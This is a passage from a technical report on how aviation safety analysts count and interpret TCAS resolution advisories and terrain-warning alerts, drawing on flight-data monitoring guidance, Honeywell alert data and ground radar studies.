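| MAC09 | Inappropriate TCAS settings | TCAS on standby or limited to TAs, transponder off, or altitude reporting off |

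The algorithm in MAC03 uses the level the crew selected on the autopilot panel because the recording does not include the controller's clearance. If a crew selects FL380 and the aircraft climbs 500 feet above it, the algorithm registers a level bust. But if the crew misheard the clearance, selected the wrong level and flew to it accurately, it registers nothing. It also wrongly registers a level bust when a crew leaves the selected level to follow an RA. EOFDM advises analysts to invalidate some of these detections because the crew acted correctly.

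MAC04 is useful because fast climbs and descents towards an assigned level cause many unnecessary RAs and are much more common than RAs. EOFDM describes an airline that found more and more of its flights exceeding its limit of 1,500 feet a minute at 1,000 feet before the assigned level. A team from its safety, operations and training departments also studied crew reports, interviewed crews and consulted other airlines. The airline then had the monitoring pilot call "2 TO GO" at 2,000 feet before the level, and tracked the proportion of flights still too fast at 1,000 feet to see whether the call worked. An airline with a dozen RAs a year might need a long time to see the same effect in its RA count.

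MAC09 also affects how analysts should read the RA rate. If a crew flies with TCAS on standby or limited to TAs, the flight counts towards exposure but cannot produce an RA. An airline where this happens often will have a lower RA rate even though its flights have less protection.

### Judging the crew's response

TCAS can prevent a collision only if the crew follows the RA. The designers assumed that a pilot starts to respond within 5 seconds of the first RA and accelerates vertically at 0.25 g. If TCAS then changes the RA, the pilot should respond within 2.5 seconds. An RA that reverses direction or calls for a faster climb or descent requires 0.35 g.

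IATA and EUROCONTROL offer airlines two ways to compare a recorded response with the one TCAS required. Method A checks the vertical speed after the RA against fixed bands. The table gives three examples in feet per minute, with negative numbers for descent.

| RA | Required | Followed | Not followed | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 1,500 to 2,000 | 1,201 to 2,200 | 0 to 1,200 | below 0 | above 2,200 |
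| Level off from a climb | −300 to 0 | −500 to 300 | 301 to 500 | above 500 | below −500 |
| Monitor vertical speed (do not climb) | no change | 300 or less | not used | above 300 | not used |

Method A is simple to apply, but it can misclassify the response of a crew that has to make a large change in vertical speed. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet a minute when TCAS issues an RA to climb at 1,500. A pilot who responds as the designers assumed does nothing for 5 seconds, then accelerates at 0.25 g, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet a minute every second. The aircraft takes another 6.2 seconds to reach the required climb. Eight seconds after the RA, it is still descending at about 50 feet a minute, and a reading taken then would be classified as an opposite response.

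Method B calculates the vertical speed this ideal pilot would have reached by the moment of assessment and compares the recorded vertical speed with it, allowing a tolerance of 300 feet a minute. In the example, it would count the RA as followed. It also has a category for weak responses, in which the crew moves in the right direction but too slowly or not far enough. In EUROCONTROL's study of European radar data, Method A counted 38% of RAs as followed after eight seconds, while Method B counted 55%.

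Method B measures pilots' behaviour better, and software now does much of the extra work it requires. IATA and EUROCONTROL supply a spreadsheet that does the calculation, and EUROCONTROL published a user guide to the *TCAS RA pilot compliance online assessment tool* (2025). IATA planned to add Method B indicators to the FDX dashboard in 2025.

Pilots occasionally start moving in the wrong direction and correct themselves within seconds. Either method can miss this, because a reading taken later may show a good response. IATA and EUROCONTROL advise airlines to look for these initial reversals specifically. When an RA tells the crew to maintain vertical speed, an analyst using either method can judge the response only if the recorder stored the rate TCAS required.

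Local settings can also change the result. EOFDM's 2022 guidance gives 3 seconds as the typical expected reaction time, although airlines may set their own limit. A crew that reacts after 4 seconds would be late by that standard, though still within the time the designers assumed. The guidance also suggests flagging any flight where the autopilot is still on 10 seconds after an RA. Some Airbus autopilots can fly the RA, so on those aircraft the flag could mark a correct response as a failure.

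An airline that applies either method has two separate indicators:

RA frequency = valid RAs ÷ flights analysed

response quality = RAs followed ÷ RAs assessed

RA frequency measures how often TCAS issued RAs, which instruct crews to maneuver or to refrain from maneuvering. It depends on traffic and flying technique, and it includes nuisance alerts. Response quality measures how well crews responded to RAs, and it depends mainly on training and procedures. If an airline had 8 RAs one year and its crews followed 4, then had 14 the next year with equal traffic and they followed 10, RA frequency rose by 75% while response quality improved from 50% to 71%. If the airline counted only the RAs its crews did not follow, it would count 4 in both years and could conclude that nothing had changed.

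In an encounter near Sudbury, Ontario, on 14 October 2016, the RAs and the poor response to one of them had unrelated causes. The crew of a departing Dash 8 airliner had cancelled its instrument clearance to avoid waiting for another Dash 8 to arrive. Both crews received an RA. One captain manoeuvred against his, which reduced the vertical separation, and the aircraft came within 0.4 NM of each other at the same altitude. His simulator training had probably not included the RA he received, which was to maintain vertical speed, and his airline's procedures permitted the manoeuvre he chose instead. Better training could have improved his response but would not have prevented the conflict. The RA count would still have been two if both crews had responded perfectly.

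The share of RAs that crews follow can also change even if their skill does not. An RA to monitor vertical speed requires the crew only to stay out of the forbidden range, which may take no action. If such RAs become more common, the share followed will probably rise. IATA and EUROCONTROL therefore recommend breaking the figures down by RA type, as well as by altitude, aircraft type and duration.

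### Is a rise from 8 to 14 real?

The airline in the example had 8 RAs one year and 14 the next, with the same number of flights analysed. The counts are small enough that chance alone could produce this 75% increase.

To see how easily, suppose the underlying rate did not change. Each of the 22 RAs was then equally likely to fall in either year, like the toss of a coin. There are 2²², or 4,194,304, equally likely ways to distribute 22 RAs between two years, and 600,370 of them put 14 or more in the second year:

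probability = 600,370 ÷ 4,194,304 ≈ 14%

An increase at least this large would therefore occur by chance about one time in seven, and a change at least this large in either direction 29% of the time. The rise is weak evidence that anything changed. The improvement in response quality is even weaker evidence, because if crews had been equally good in both years, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 29% of the time.

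Analysts can easily overstate such evidence. EOFDM suggests comparing the latest count with a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of a given number of independent events when their average is known. This suits an airline that has estimated its average from many years of data. Here, the 8 is one year's count and could have been unusually low. Treating it as the true long-term average gives only a 3.4% chance of 14 or more, which makes the evidence look much more convincing.

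The coin-toss calculation needs adjusting if traffic changed. With 20% more flights in the second year, each RA would have a 55% chance of falling in that year, and 14 or more would do so 26% of the time. Both calculations assume that RAs occur independently, but one awkward departure route may cause several, and a conflict between two of the airline's own aircraft can add two at once. Such clusters make uneven years more common, so the evidence is weaker than a 14% probability would imply.

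Weak evidence of a rise does not show that the rate stayed the same. With 22 RAs in total, at least 16 would have to fall in the second year before the probability of so large a rise by chance dropped below 5%. If the underlying rate had risen by 75%, the second year would have 16 or more only about a quarter of the time, so an airline that waited for that result would usually miss the deterioration. With ten times as many RAs, a rise from 80 to 140 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 pairs of years.

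A single airline rarely has that many. It can examine each RA individually, as IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend, and look for a common cause such as one route or one runway. It can also track a more frequent precursor, such as fast climbs towards an assigned level, although a change in its frequency would not prove that the RA rate had changed.

### What one airline's recordings leave out

An airline's recordings show that its aircraft received an RA, but not how the intruder moved, what the intruder's crew intended or what clearance they had. Without the intruder's track, the airline cannot apply ICAO's test for a nuisance alert, so it can only count activations. IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend that the airline work with the air traffic service provider, which can see both aircraft and knows what the controller told them.

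Each airline also has recordings only from its own flights. If two airlines' aircraft come into conflict and an RA sounds in only one cockpit, the other airline's recordings will not contain it, even if that airline's aircraft caused the conflict. If ten airlines each have one RA a year on the same route, the route could look unremarkable to each of them despite the total of ten.

Pooling the data through a programme such as FDX addresses this and also increases the numbers. But the pool covers only the airlines that join, and IATA's *SIRM Insights* identifies low participation as a problem. The pool also removes identifying details, which is why the NTSB objected to relying on such programmes.

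Airlines restrict access to recorded flight data because crews have to trust that nobody will use routine recordings to punish them, and a tail number with a date can be enough to identify a crew. When a pilot has not reported an RA, usually only a designated gatekeeper may contact the crew and ask for a report. EOFDM warns that even a summary indicator can reveal who was flying if it covers few flights, because a reader could compare it with the airline's schedule.

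## Counting terrain warnings

Flight recorders also log terrain warnings, so an airline can count them in much the same way as RAs. An analyst with a terrain database can work out how close the aircraft came to the ground, which is easier than working out how close it came to an intruder, because an airline's recordings do not show how the intruder moved. Finding out why the warning sounded is harder, because many terrain warnings come from old or wrong data in the warning system rather than from danger.

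Airlines need to count terrain warnings because the accidents have become rare. IATA's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain Accident Analysis Report* (2018) lists 47 accidents of controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) from 2008 to 2017, including 42 fatal ones that killed 892 people. The rate fell from 0.24 per million flights in 2008 to 0.02 in 2017, and IATA recorded only one accident a year from 2015 to 2017. An Airbus analysis cited by the Flight Safety Foundation found that the rate fell by a factor of seven between 1997 and 2017. IATA attributes much of the decline to terrain warning systems, but also mentions better approach guidance and training.

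The 47% figure that people often cite for these accidents is easy to misread. The 2018 report counts 47 accidents, or 6% of all the accidents IATA recorded. IATA's earlier *CFIT* (2016) covers 2005 to 2014 and reports that 32 of 67 accidents (47.7%) happened during the approach. Neither number measures how many warnings are unwanted or how many crews fail to respond.

Turboprops had 33 of the 47 accidents, but counts from flight data are weakest for them. European rules require recorders to log terrain warnings only on aeroplanes above 27,000 kg that received their first airworthiness certificate from April 1998 onwards, and many turboprop airliners are lighter than that.

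### What a warning can reveal

The type of warning gives a first clue to what went wrong earlier. The best published evidence comes from Honeywell's EGPWS units, which store data about their alerts. Yasuo Ishihara of Honeywell analysed the alerts from more than 18 million flights between 1997 and mid-2012. Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, and IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019) summarise the results. The last column of the table gives other explanations Ishihara found.

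| Warning | Possible failure upstream | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| High rate of descent | Unstable approach | Noisy altitude signal on older Boeing 747s |
| Ground rising quickly beneath | Descent below the safe altitude, or a controller's vector that is too low | Old software, or no satellite position |
| Loss of height after take-off | Poor control of the climb | Training circuits, or a departure that levels off very low |
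| Too low without gear or flaps | Approach too fast to extend the flaps | Faulty radio altimeter or switch |
| Below the glide path | Early descent | Wrong guidance signal |
| Terrain ahead, or too low for the distance to the runway | Premature descent, or a wrong altimeter setting | Runway missing from the database, or wrong position |

A wrong altimeter setting is dangerous because the crew may not realize the aircraft is too low. An altimeter measures air pressure, and the crew has to set the reference pressure for the area. Near the ground, each hectopascal corresponds to about 28 feet. If a crew sets 1,015 hectopascals when the correct value is 1,005, the altimeter reads about 280 feet too high, so an aircraft that seems to be on the correct path is that far below it. A wrong setting was the most probable reason a Learjet flew into the sea near Masset, British Columbia, in January 1995.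 In May 2022 an airliner flew an approach to Paris Charles de Gaulle with a wrong setting, and the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, investigated.

If an EGPWS unit gets its altitude from the barometric altimeter, a wrong altimeter setting gives it the same false altitude as the crew, and its look-ahead warning may come too late. Newer units can calculate a "geometric altitude" from satellite, radio altimeter and pressure data, and this altitude does not depend on the crew's setting. An airline with these units may therefore record more warnings from altimeter errors.

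Controllers can also cause a warning. SKYbrary's *CFIT Precursors and Defences* lists radar vectors below the minimum vectoring altitude, or towards high ground, among the precursors of controlled flight into terrain. To identify such a vector, the analyst needs the controller's instruction as well as the flight data. The analyst also needs to know the software version. In software released in 2003, Honeywell lowered the ceiling of the rising-ground mode to 950 feet so that it would not alert when a controller was properly keeping an aircraft 1,000 feet above terrain. The same warning can therefore result from either a bad vector or old software.

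### The European indicator

European authorities have defined a standard indicator for terrain warnings, called CFIT.1. It comes from the European Authorities Coordination Group on Flight Data Monitoring (EAFDM), a partnership between EASA and national regulators that is separate from the operators' forum, EOFDM. According to EAFDM's *Developing Standardised FDM-Based Indicators* (2016), the indicator registers an event when the recording contains any of the following:

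- a hard warning, such as "pull up", which orders the crew to act
- several soft warnings, such as "sink rate", within a few minutes
- one soft warning that lasts several seconds

A CFIT.1 count differs from a count of activations because one brief "sink rate" alert does not register, and three within two minutes can register as a single event. To judge severity, EAFDM suggests adding up how long the soft warnings lasted and noting whether there was at least one genuine hard warning. Each airline chooses the exact time limits, so two airlines can get different counts from identical flights.

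EAFDM advises analysts to presume that every hard warning is genuine and examine it carefully, because the warning is the last automatic defence before a collision with the ground. This rule is sensible for deciding what to investigate but would be poor for estimating demands, since many of the warnings turn out to be unwanted. EAFDM suggests using crew reports to identify unwanted warnings and removing the causes of any that recur.

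The recording may also omit the type of warning. Some aircraft store a single on-off signal for the whole system, which on some aircraft models also warns of wind shear and steep bank angles. A count of "terrain warnings" from these aircraft can include events unrelated to terrain.

### Precursors to track beside it

CFIT.1 does not show how the aircraft got into trouble, so airlines need earlier signs. EOFDM's *Review of Controlled Flight Into Terrain (CFIT) Precursors From an FDM Perspective* makes 14 recommendations and rates each by how much it influences the outcome of the analysis and how complex the technique is. The table shows seven of them.

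| Code | What to detect | Influence | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIT02 | Wrong altimeter setting | Medium | Low |
| CFIT03 | Flight below the minimum sector altitude | High | Low |
| CFIT04 | Deviation below the glide path | Medium | Medium |
| CFIT07 | Descent from the wrong point | Medium | Medium |
| CFIT08 | Inadequate response to a terrain warning | High | High |
| CFIT11 | Low energy or unstable approach | Medium | Medium |
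| CFIT14 | Reduced time to terrain impact | High | High |

Flight below the minimum sector altitude is the only one of the 14 that combines high influence with low complexity. That altitude gives at least 1,000 feet of clearance above all terrain and obstacles within 25 NM of a radio beacon, or within one sector of that circle. An algorithm can easily compare it with the recorded altitude, but every aircraft must go below it to land, so analysts have to exclude normal approaches.

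Software can find wrong altimeter settings by comparing the recorded setting with the airport's weather report, or the altimeter reading with the known elevation of the runway. Either check can find an error on a flight where the crew landed safely and no warning sounded. An airline can then count how often this first step towards a collision with terrain occurs.

Time to impact is harder to calculate than distance, but it comes closer to measuring actual danger. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 180 knots, half a nautical mile from a mountain slope. If it stays parallel to the slope, the two will never meet. If it turns 10 degrees towards the mountain, it closes at about 31 knots and has 58 seconds left. If it turns 30 degrees, it closes at 90 knots and has 20 seconds. A count based on distance would treat all three situations alike. EOFDM has not set a time threshold and says that finding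 a suitable one needs research.

This calculation needs good terrain data. One free database that EOFDM considered has points about 1 km apart and height errors of 30 to 500 metres, so it could miss a narrow ridge. Others have points 30 metres apart or less. When the aircraft is below about 2,500 feet, analysts can check a database by comparing its heights with the radio altimeter readings.

### Why so many warnings are unwanted

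Ishihara's analysis gives a breakdown of the causes of alerts from the look-ahead function and from the functions that warn when an aircraft is too low for its distance from a runway. IATA published these shares:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Runway missing from the database | 44% |
| Position error in the flight management system | 13% |
| Manoeuvring close to terrain in visual flight | 12% |
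| Altimeter set to read zero at the runway, without geometric altitude | 9% |
| Terrain data too coarse | 7% |
| Error in the terrain database | 5% |
| Satellite navigation anomaly | 3% |
| Error in the runway database | 3% |
| Premature descent, or flight towards terrain or an obstacle | 2% |
| Altimeter error | 1% |
| Other | 1% |

If a runway is missing from the database, the system treats a normal landing there as a descent into the ground. Missing runways caused almost half the alerts, usually because the airline had not installed the latest database. Only the 2% of alerts for premature descent or flight towards terrain clearly look like demands. Alerts in visual flight close to terrain are mostly nuisance alerts, because the crew can see the ground. Most of the remaining alerts are false alerts.

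Suppose an airline has 100 such alerts a year in these proportions. If dangerous descents double, from 2 to 4, the total rises only to 102. If a database update instead eliminates all the missing-runway alerts, the total falls to 56, although the crews fly exactly as before.

These shares may not hold today, because the records end in 2012. Airlines also chose whether to contribute data, and IATA states that it has not verified Honeywell's findings. Honeywell makes the equipment and recommends the upgrades that would reduce the alerts. Still, the finding that old databases cause false alerts does not depend on the exact percentages, because it follows from how the system works.

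Other types of alert have different causes. Of the alerts for flying too low without gear or flaps extended, 57% were false, mainly because of faulty radio altimeters. Of the alerts for rising ground, 98% occurred on aircraft with old software, no satellite position or no geometric altitude. That share could reflect how many flights these aircraft made, but even if they had made 80% of all flights, their alert rate would have been about 12 times that of the others.

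Don Bateman, a Honeywell engineer who worked on both GPWS and EGPWS, argued that upgrades could remove nearly all unwanted alerts. His *Indispensable Upgrades* (2008) put the rate of unwanted alerts on properly equipped aircraft at less than one per 20,000 flights. At that time, more than half of the 18,000 large jets with EGPWS had no direct satellite position. The situation seemed better by 2016, when airlines that answered an IATA survey said that about 75% of their fleets had direct satellite position, counting each aircraft type at each airline as one fleet. But North American airlines gave only 6% of the answers despite having 30% of the world's traffic, so the result may not represent all airlines.

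The survey also suggests that outdated databases remained common. Of 131 airlines that described how often they updated, 32 could take longer than three months. IATA considered three months timely because it understood that manufacturers issued updates that often. By 2019 Honeywell was issuing one every 56 days, so an airline that met the three-month standard could still be missing a new runway from its database for weeks.

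Upgrades do not solve the problem everywhere. IATA found the systems poorly suited to visual flying in mountains, where a crew may routinely and safely pass close to terrain, so the system alerts even when the position and database are correct. The approaches at some airports also cause unwanted alerts. Ishihara found many unwanted glide path alerts at Kos in Greece and Madeira in Portugal, on newer Boeing 737s that were following the correct path but calculating their deviation from it wrongly.

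EOFDM recommends monitoring warnings by airport as well as by fleet. Repeated warnings on one approach may mean that the procedure brings aircraft too close to terrain, or that the warning system needs adjusting for that approach. Weather or crews deviating from the procedure may also cause them. An analyst who dismisses them all as nuisance alerts could overlook a badly designed approach.

### What the recordings lack

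Bateman was responding to a study by the FAA and the airline industry that used flight data to investigate unwanted terrain alerts. He objected that the data did not identify the manufacturer, model, software version, database version or source of the aircraft's position. Without these details, an analyst may find that one airport has many alerts but miss that the aircraft involved all had old databases.

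The EGPWS unit's memory fills some of these gaps. It stores the flight path from 20 seconds before each alert to 10 seconds after it, along with the software and database versions. But under an agreement that airlines and pilot associations reached in 1995, it stores no date, time or aircraft registration. It also doesn't record the weather, which determines whether the crew could see the terrain.

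Each record therefore has details that the other lacks, and the two are hard to match without a shared date or registration. Bateman had an interest in defending Honeywell's equipment, but his objection is sound, and it applies to any airline that relies on flight data alone. An airline could solve much of the problem by keeping a dated list of the software and database on each aircraft and linking it to the flight data by registration.

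### How crews respond

At night or in cloud, crews should respond immediately to both cautions and warnings. In daylight with good visibility, they should correct the flight path until the alert stops or they are sure the path is safe. After a hard warning, crews apply maximum power and climb as steeply as the aircraft safely can.

Ishihara measured the response as the time until the aircraft's nose rose by more than 1.4 degrees. When crews responded, they most often did so in about two seconds. He had expected crews to respond faster and more often to "pull up" than to milder alerts, but found little difference. The evidence is limited because many of the alerts may have occurred in good visibility, when the crew did not have to climb, and because the recording stops after 10 seconds, so a later response cannot be distinguished from no response.

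The accident record gives clearer evidence of poor responses, though from very few cases. In nine accidents that IATA studied in detail, it found no sign that any terrain warning system had malfunctioned. In some of these accidents, the warning came early enough, but the crew reacted late or did not climb properly. In one, the captain may have heard warnings on the same approach before, in good weather. Other pilots said they could not fly that approach without setting off a warning. IATA suggests that pilots can learn from such experience to expect warnings and disregard them.

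Unwanted warnings can therefore make crews respond less effectively to later warnings that are needed. As with RAs, an airline should measure how often warnings occur separately from how well crews respond. Reducing the number of warnings may matter most because it affects whether crews believe the remaining ones.

### Interference with satellite navigation

Jamming blocks satellite navigation signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. Because the look-ahead function depends on the aircraft's position, either kind of interference can distort a count of terrain warnings by triggering false alerts or preventing needed ones.

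The recommended direct connection between EGPWS and satellite navigation reduces unwanted alerts when the signals are good, but it also lets false signals reach the warning system directly. The 3% share for satellite anomalies in Honeywell's data is a poor guide to the present problem, because the data stop in 2012, before the rise in reports of navigation outages that EVAIR recorded.

Suppose an airline normally has 40 terrain warnings a year, and its flights through an area of interference add 20 false ones. The count rises by 50%, although the aircraft have come no closer to terrain. If crews then start switching the system off in that area, the count may fall back to 40 or lower. The crews would have lost a protection, but the problem would seem to have gone away.

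IATA warned in 2016 that pilots who hear too many unwanted warnings may ignore them or switch the system off. In slides for a workshop in Abuja, IATA (2025) recommended procedures to keep EGPWS on at all times, and recommended reporting any interference promptly to the authorities and controllers. To interpret the count, an airline also needs to know which flights had the system off or degraded, and to exclude them from the exposure.

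Analysts can identify many of the false warnings afterwards by comparing the satellite position with the position from the aircraft's inertial sensors, and the expected height above terrain with the radio altimeter reading. They should count warnings caused by interference separately rather than discard them, because these warnings still affect crews and can suppress RAs.

### When no warning sounds

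Terrain-warning systems give the least protection close to the runway, where they sometimes do not activate even when a warning is needed. On the night of 26 July 2002, a FedEx Boeing 727 was making a visual approach to Tallahassee, Florida. Lights beside the runway showed that it was too low, but the crew did not respond, and the aircraft hit trees and crashed short of the runway. Its older GPWS met the rules of the time but gave no warning because it was not designed to detect this kind of approach.

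According to Bateman, current software with a satellite position would have given a "too low, terrain" warning about 20 seconds before impact. EGPWS with older software would also have given no warning. The difference comes from the terrain clearance floor, the height below which the system warns at each distance from the runway. In older versions, the floor began between 0.5 and 1 NM from the runway and rose by 100 feet per NM. Since 2003 it has begun at 0.25 NM and risen by 200 feet over the first mile.

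At 1.25 NM from the runway, where a normal approach is more than 400 feet high, the old software warned only below a floor of 25 to 75 feet. The new software raises that floor to 200 feet, so an aircraft at 150 feet would cause a warning only with the new software. In 2006, an aircraft with EGPWS struck power lines about 1,200 metres short of a runway without any warning, because it had the old software and no direct satellite position. With both upgrades, the crew would have had more than 30 seconds' warning.

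Even EGPWS can miss such an approach. On 13 April 2013, an aircraft with the system hit the sea close to the runway without entering the region where the system would alert. A warning can also sound too late to help. In August 2013, a cargo aircraft on a night approach received a "sink rate" alert at about 250 feet, but "too low, terrain" sounded only after the aircraft had hit trees. A simple count would still include that second alert as an activation.

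### Reading a rise, a fall or a zero

A rise in terrain warnings may mean that more crews are descending too early or flying unstable approaches. It can also come from flights to a new airport missing from the database, from interference, or from software that alerts earlier near the runway. If early descents are the cause, descents below the safe altitude and below the glide path should usually become more common too, including on flights without a warning. If they do not, and the extra warnings come from one airport or one software version, the data or the equipment is the more likely cause.

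The number of terrain warnings can fall because crews are flying better approaches, because a database update has removed false alerts, or because crews have switched the system off. The first two are good news and the third is bad, although a database update does not improve the upstream safety layers. An upgrade may also remove dozens of unwanted alerts and add a few needed ones close to the runway, which lowers the total even though the system has become better at detecting danger.

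A year with no warnings is only limited evidence that an airline's warning rate is low. If warnings occur independently at a rate of 1.5 per 10,000 flights, an airline that makes 20,000 flights a year would expect three a year, but would have none in about 5% of years by chance. A year with none is therefore strong evidence only against rates higher than 1.5 per 10,000. Bateman estimates that an airline with up-to-date equipment would have less than one unwanted alert in 20,000 flights, so a year with none may be quite ordinary for such an airline.

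A count of zero terrain warnings may mean that the recorder did not store the warnings, that the software failed to find them, or that the aircraft's equipment could not detect the most dangerous approaches. Before accepting a zero, an analyst should test the software, as for RAs, and check which system each aircraft carried. The analyst should then use the recorded flight path and a separate terrain database to look for flights that came too close to terrain without a warning.

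## Resolution advisories recorded from the ground

Ground radar can record RAs that crews never report, and from every operator at once. An aircraft with an active RA can transmit the details to the ground in a message called the RA downlink. The same radar tracks the intruder, so analysts can see how both aircraft moved and how far apart they passed, which one airline's recordings do not show. The radar data do not include the controller's clearances, so analysts have to infer whether each aircraft was where it was supposed to be.

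### How an RA reaches the ground

The downlink uses Mode S, a type of radar that interrogates each aircraft by its own address. If the aircraft has an RA, its transponder can add the type of RA and details of the intruder to its reply. The antenna has to turn before the radar can interrogate the same aircraft again, so updates come about every 4 seconds in European data and every 4.6 seconds from American short-range radars. The message has no timestamp, and the RA may have started at any point since the previous update. The message also omits the speed limit for an RA to monitor vertical speed, so analysts can count these RAs but cannot judge from the radar data whether the crew obeyed them.

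A ground station can also pick up RAs without interrogating aircraft, by listening on 1030 MHz, the frequency on which aircraft with TCAS broadcast their RAs and exchange coordination messages. SESAR JU, the European Union's partnership for air traffic management research, tested a network of such stations in upper airspace for more than three years. The system filtered out false advisories and delivered valid ones within two seconds. Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and the United Kingdom have since implemented it. SESAR JU expects that further work will be needed before controllers can use the information live.

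Before counting the messages, analysts merge duplicates, since one RA usually appears in several radar updates and more than one radar may receive it. They also remove messages that do not describe a real RA. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II performance in European TMAs* (2009), a study of terminal areas (the busy controlled airspace around major airports), excluded empty and erroneous messages, along with RAs that TCAS had issued against harmless aircraft because it had received garbled transponder replies. Those RAs were false alerts rather than recording errors, so excluding them makes sense for a study of close encounters but lowers the count of activations.

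Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, removed corrupted and inconsistent messages and any RA that appeared in only one radar update. The last rule probably removes some real RAs. With a radar that updates every four seconds, it would discard about three-quarters of the shortest RAs, which last five seconds, because they would appear in only one update.

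### Recorded rates

The terminal-area study covered three European areas for three months between November 2007 and March 2008. Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL used a year of radar data from the dense core airspace of western and central Europe. The largest dataset is American. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, analysed RAs from the Boston, Philadelphia, New York, Southern California and Dallas terminal areas. They work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which processes the FAA's RA recordings.

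| | European terminal areas | US terminal areas | Core European airspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Winter 2007–08 | 2008 and 2009 | One year, before mid-2020 |
| TCAS version | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.1 (assumed) |
| RAs | 191 | 36,689 | 1,256 |
| Flight hours | About 140,000 | Not stated | Over 9 million |
| Flight hours per RA | 540 to 1,900, by area | Not stated | About 7,200 |

The last rate is the number of flight hours divided by the number of RAs, counting only the first RA that each aircraft received in an encounter. RAs were therefore about ten times rarer per flight hour than in the three terminal areas together, which had one per 730 hours. The difference does not show that separation improved tenfold between the studies, because flights spend less than half an hour in a terminal area on each departure or arrival, and other traffic is closest during that time. Two-thirds of the RAs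 in the terminal areas occurred below 5,000 feet, while two-thirds of the climb, descend and level-off RAs in core European airspace occurred above FL180.

RA rates differed by a factor of more than three even among terminal areas. The highest rate was 127 RAs in 68,400 flight hours and the lowest was 7 in 13,500, a count small enough that chance could account for some of the difference. EUROCONTROL also expected summer data to contain more RAs, because private pilots fly less in winter.

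The radar rate also provides a rough check on crew reports. In a two-week sample of Michalski and Drozdowski's data, airline flights averaged 1.9 hours within radar coverage. If that average held for the whole year, one RA per 7,200 hours would correspond to about 2.7 RAs per 10,000 flights. EVAIR's voluntary reports gave 0.48 per 10,000 flights in 2018 and 0.42 in 2019, about a sixth of the radar figure. The gap suggests that most RAs in European airspace never reach EVAIR, but it doesn't measure the share reported, because the two sources cover different airspace and the radar data include business and military aircraft.

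### Visual traffic 500 feet away

Many RAs occur between aircraft that are as far apart as they are supposed to be. Airliners fly under instrument flight rules, with a controller responsible for separating them from each other. Many light aircraft and helicopters fly under visual flight rules, in which pilots look out for other traffic. American controllers keep instrument flights 1,000 feet apart vertically, but they commonly keep an instrument flight only 500 feet above or below a visual one. Where they do not control the visual flight, the rules for cruising altitudes produce the same 500-foot gap, because instrument flights cruise at whole thousands of feet and visual flights cruise at whole thousands plus 500.

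The TCAS vertical threshold at these altitudes is 600 feet. Two level aircraft 500 feet apart therefore always meet the vertical condition for an RA, and TCAS will issue one if they also come close enough horizontally. Olszta and Olson automatically sorted the 36,689 American RAs by how the two aircraft were moving and their vertical distance as they passed. All figures are shares of that total.

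| Vertical movement | All | Passed about 500 ft apart | Passed about 1,000 ft apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both level | 57% | 51% | 0% |
| One level, one levelling off | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| Both levelling off | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Other | 17% | not classified | not classified |
| Total | 100% | 66% | 7% |

Olszta and Olson concluded that about three-quarters of the RAs may have come from normal and safe procedures. The total therefore depends heavily on where visual flights are allowed. In Class A airspace, which excludes them, no RA involved 500-foot spacing and 71% involved a level-off at 1,000 feet. In Class E, where they fly freely, 70% involved 500-foot spacing. The share was 67% in Class B airspace around the busiest airports, even though controllers clear every aircraft there. Olszta and Olson attribute the Class B figure to traffic-reporting, medical and police flights that controllers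 allow through.

Whether such an RA is a nuisance depends on the definition. Olszta and Olson cite ICAO's general description of an unnecessary RA as one issued when there is no risk of collision, which may include RAs between correctly spaced aircraft. Under ICAO's geometric test, however, an RA between two aircraft that would have passed 500 feet and 0.4 NM apart is not a nuisance, because those distances are inside the test's limits of 750 feet and 1.2 NM. An analyst could therefore classify two-thirds of the American RAs either way.

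The designers of TCAS expected these encounters and set the thresholds so that level aircraft 500 feet apart vertically would usually receive only an RA to monitor vertical speed, which warns the crew not to move towards the other aircraft. In 90% of the level encounters at this separation, TCAS issued only RAs of this type. If one aircraft suddenly descended towards the other at 2,000 feet a minute, it would cover the 500 feet in 15 seconds. Olszta and Olson therefore caution against removing these RAs from the logic just to reduce alerts.

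Some encounters with visual traffic are much closer than the procedure intends. In about a tenth of the American encounters between level aircraft (roughly 2,100), the two generally passed less than 500 feet apart. The European terminal areas had a similar mixture. A large group of RAs there occurred at about 2,600 feet, typically when an airliner on approach crossed a light aircraft flying just below the controlled airspace, and the two passed 510 feet and 0.4 NM apart on average. But in 80% of the 19 encounters in which the crew did not follow an RA to climb or descend, the aircraft had lost the usual 500 feet of separation. Excluding all RAs against visual traffic as normal operations would discard these close encounters too, a mistake that would matter for the RAs recorded near Washington before the collision of January 2025.

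### Levelling off below another aircraft

The 1,000-foot cases are fewer in the American data but harder to interpret. For example, one aircraft may be climbing at 3,000 feet a minute to its cleared level of FL130 while another flies level at FL140. When the climbing aircraft is 1,500 feet below the other, it is 30 seconds from the other's altitude. The RA threshold at that height is 30 seconds, so if the aircraft are also close enough horizontally, TCAS can issue an RA even though the climbing aircraft is still 500 feet below FL130 and both crews are following their clearances.

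Vertical speed determines whether this happens. An aircraft climbing at less than 2,000 feet a minute would take more than 30 seconds to cover the 1,000 feet between the two levels, so it reaches its own level before it meets the altitude test. Above FL200 the threshold is 35 seconds and the limit falls to about 1,700 feet a minute. ICAO's recommended maximum of 1,500 feet a minute near the assigned level is below both limits, but it helps less when one aircraft climbs and the other descends towards adjacent levels. At 1,500 feet a minute each, they close at 3,000 feet a minute and can meet the test when each still has 250 feet to go.

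Olszta and Olson found concentrations of these RAs near Los Angeles and Dallas/Fort Worth, at points where arriving and departing aircraft cross at published altitudes 1,000 feet apart. The European terminal areas had a second, smaller peak between FL100 and FL140 for the same reason. In core European airspace, 65% of RAs lasting at least eight seconds were level-off RAs.

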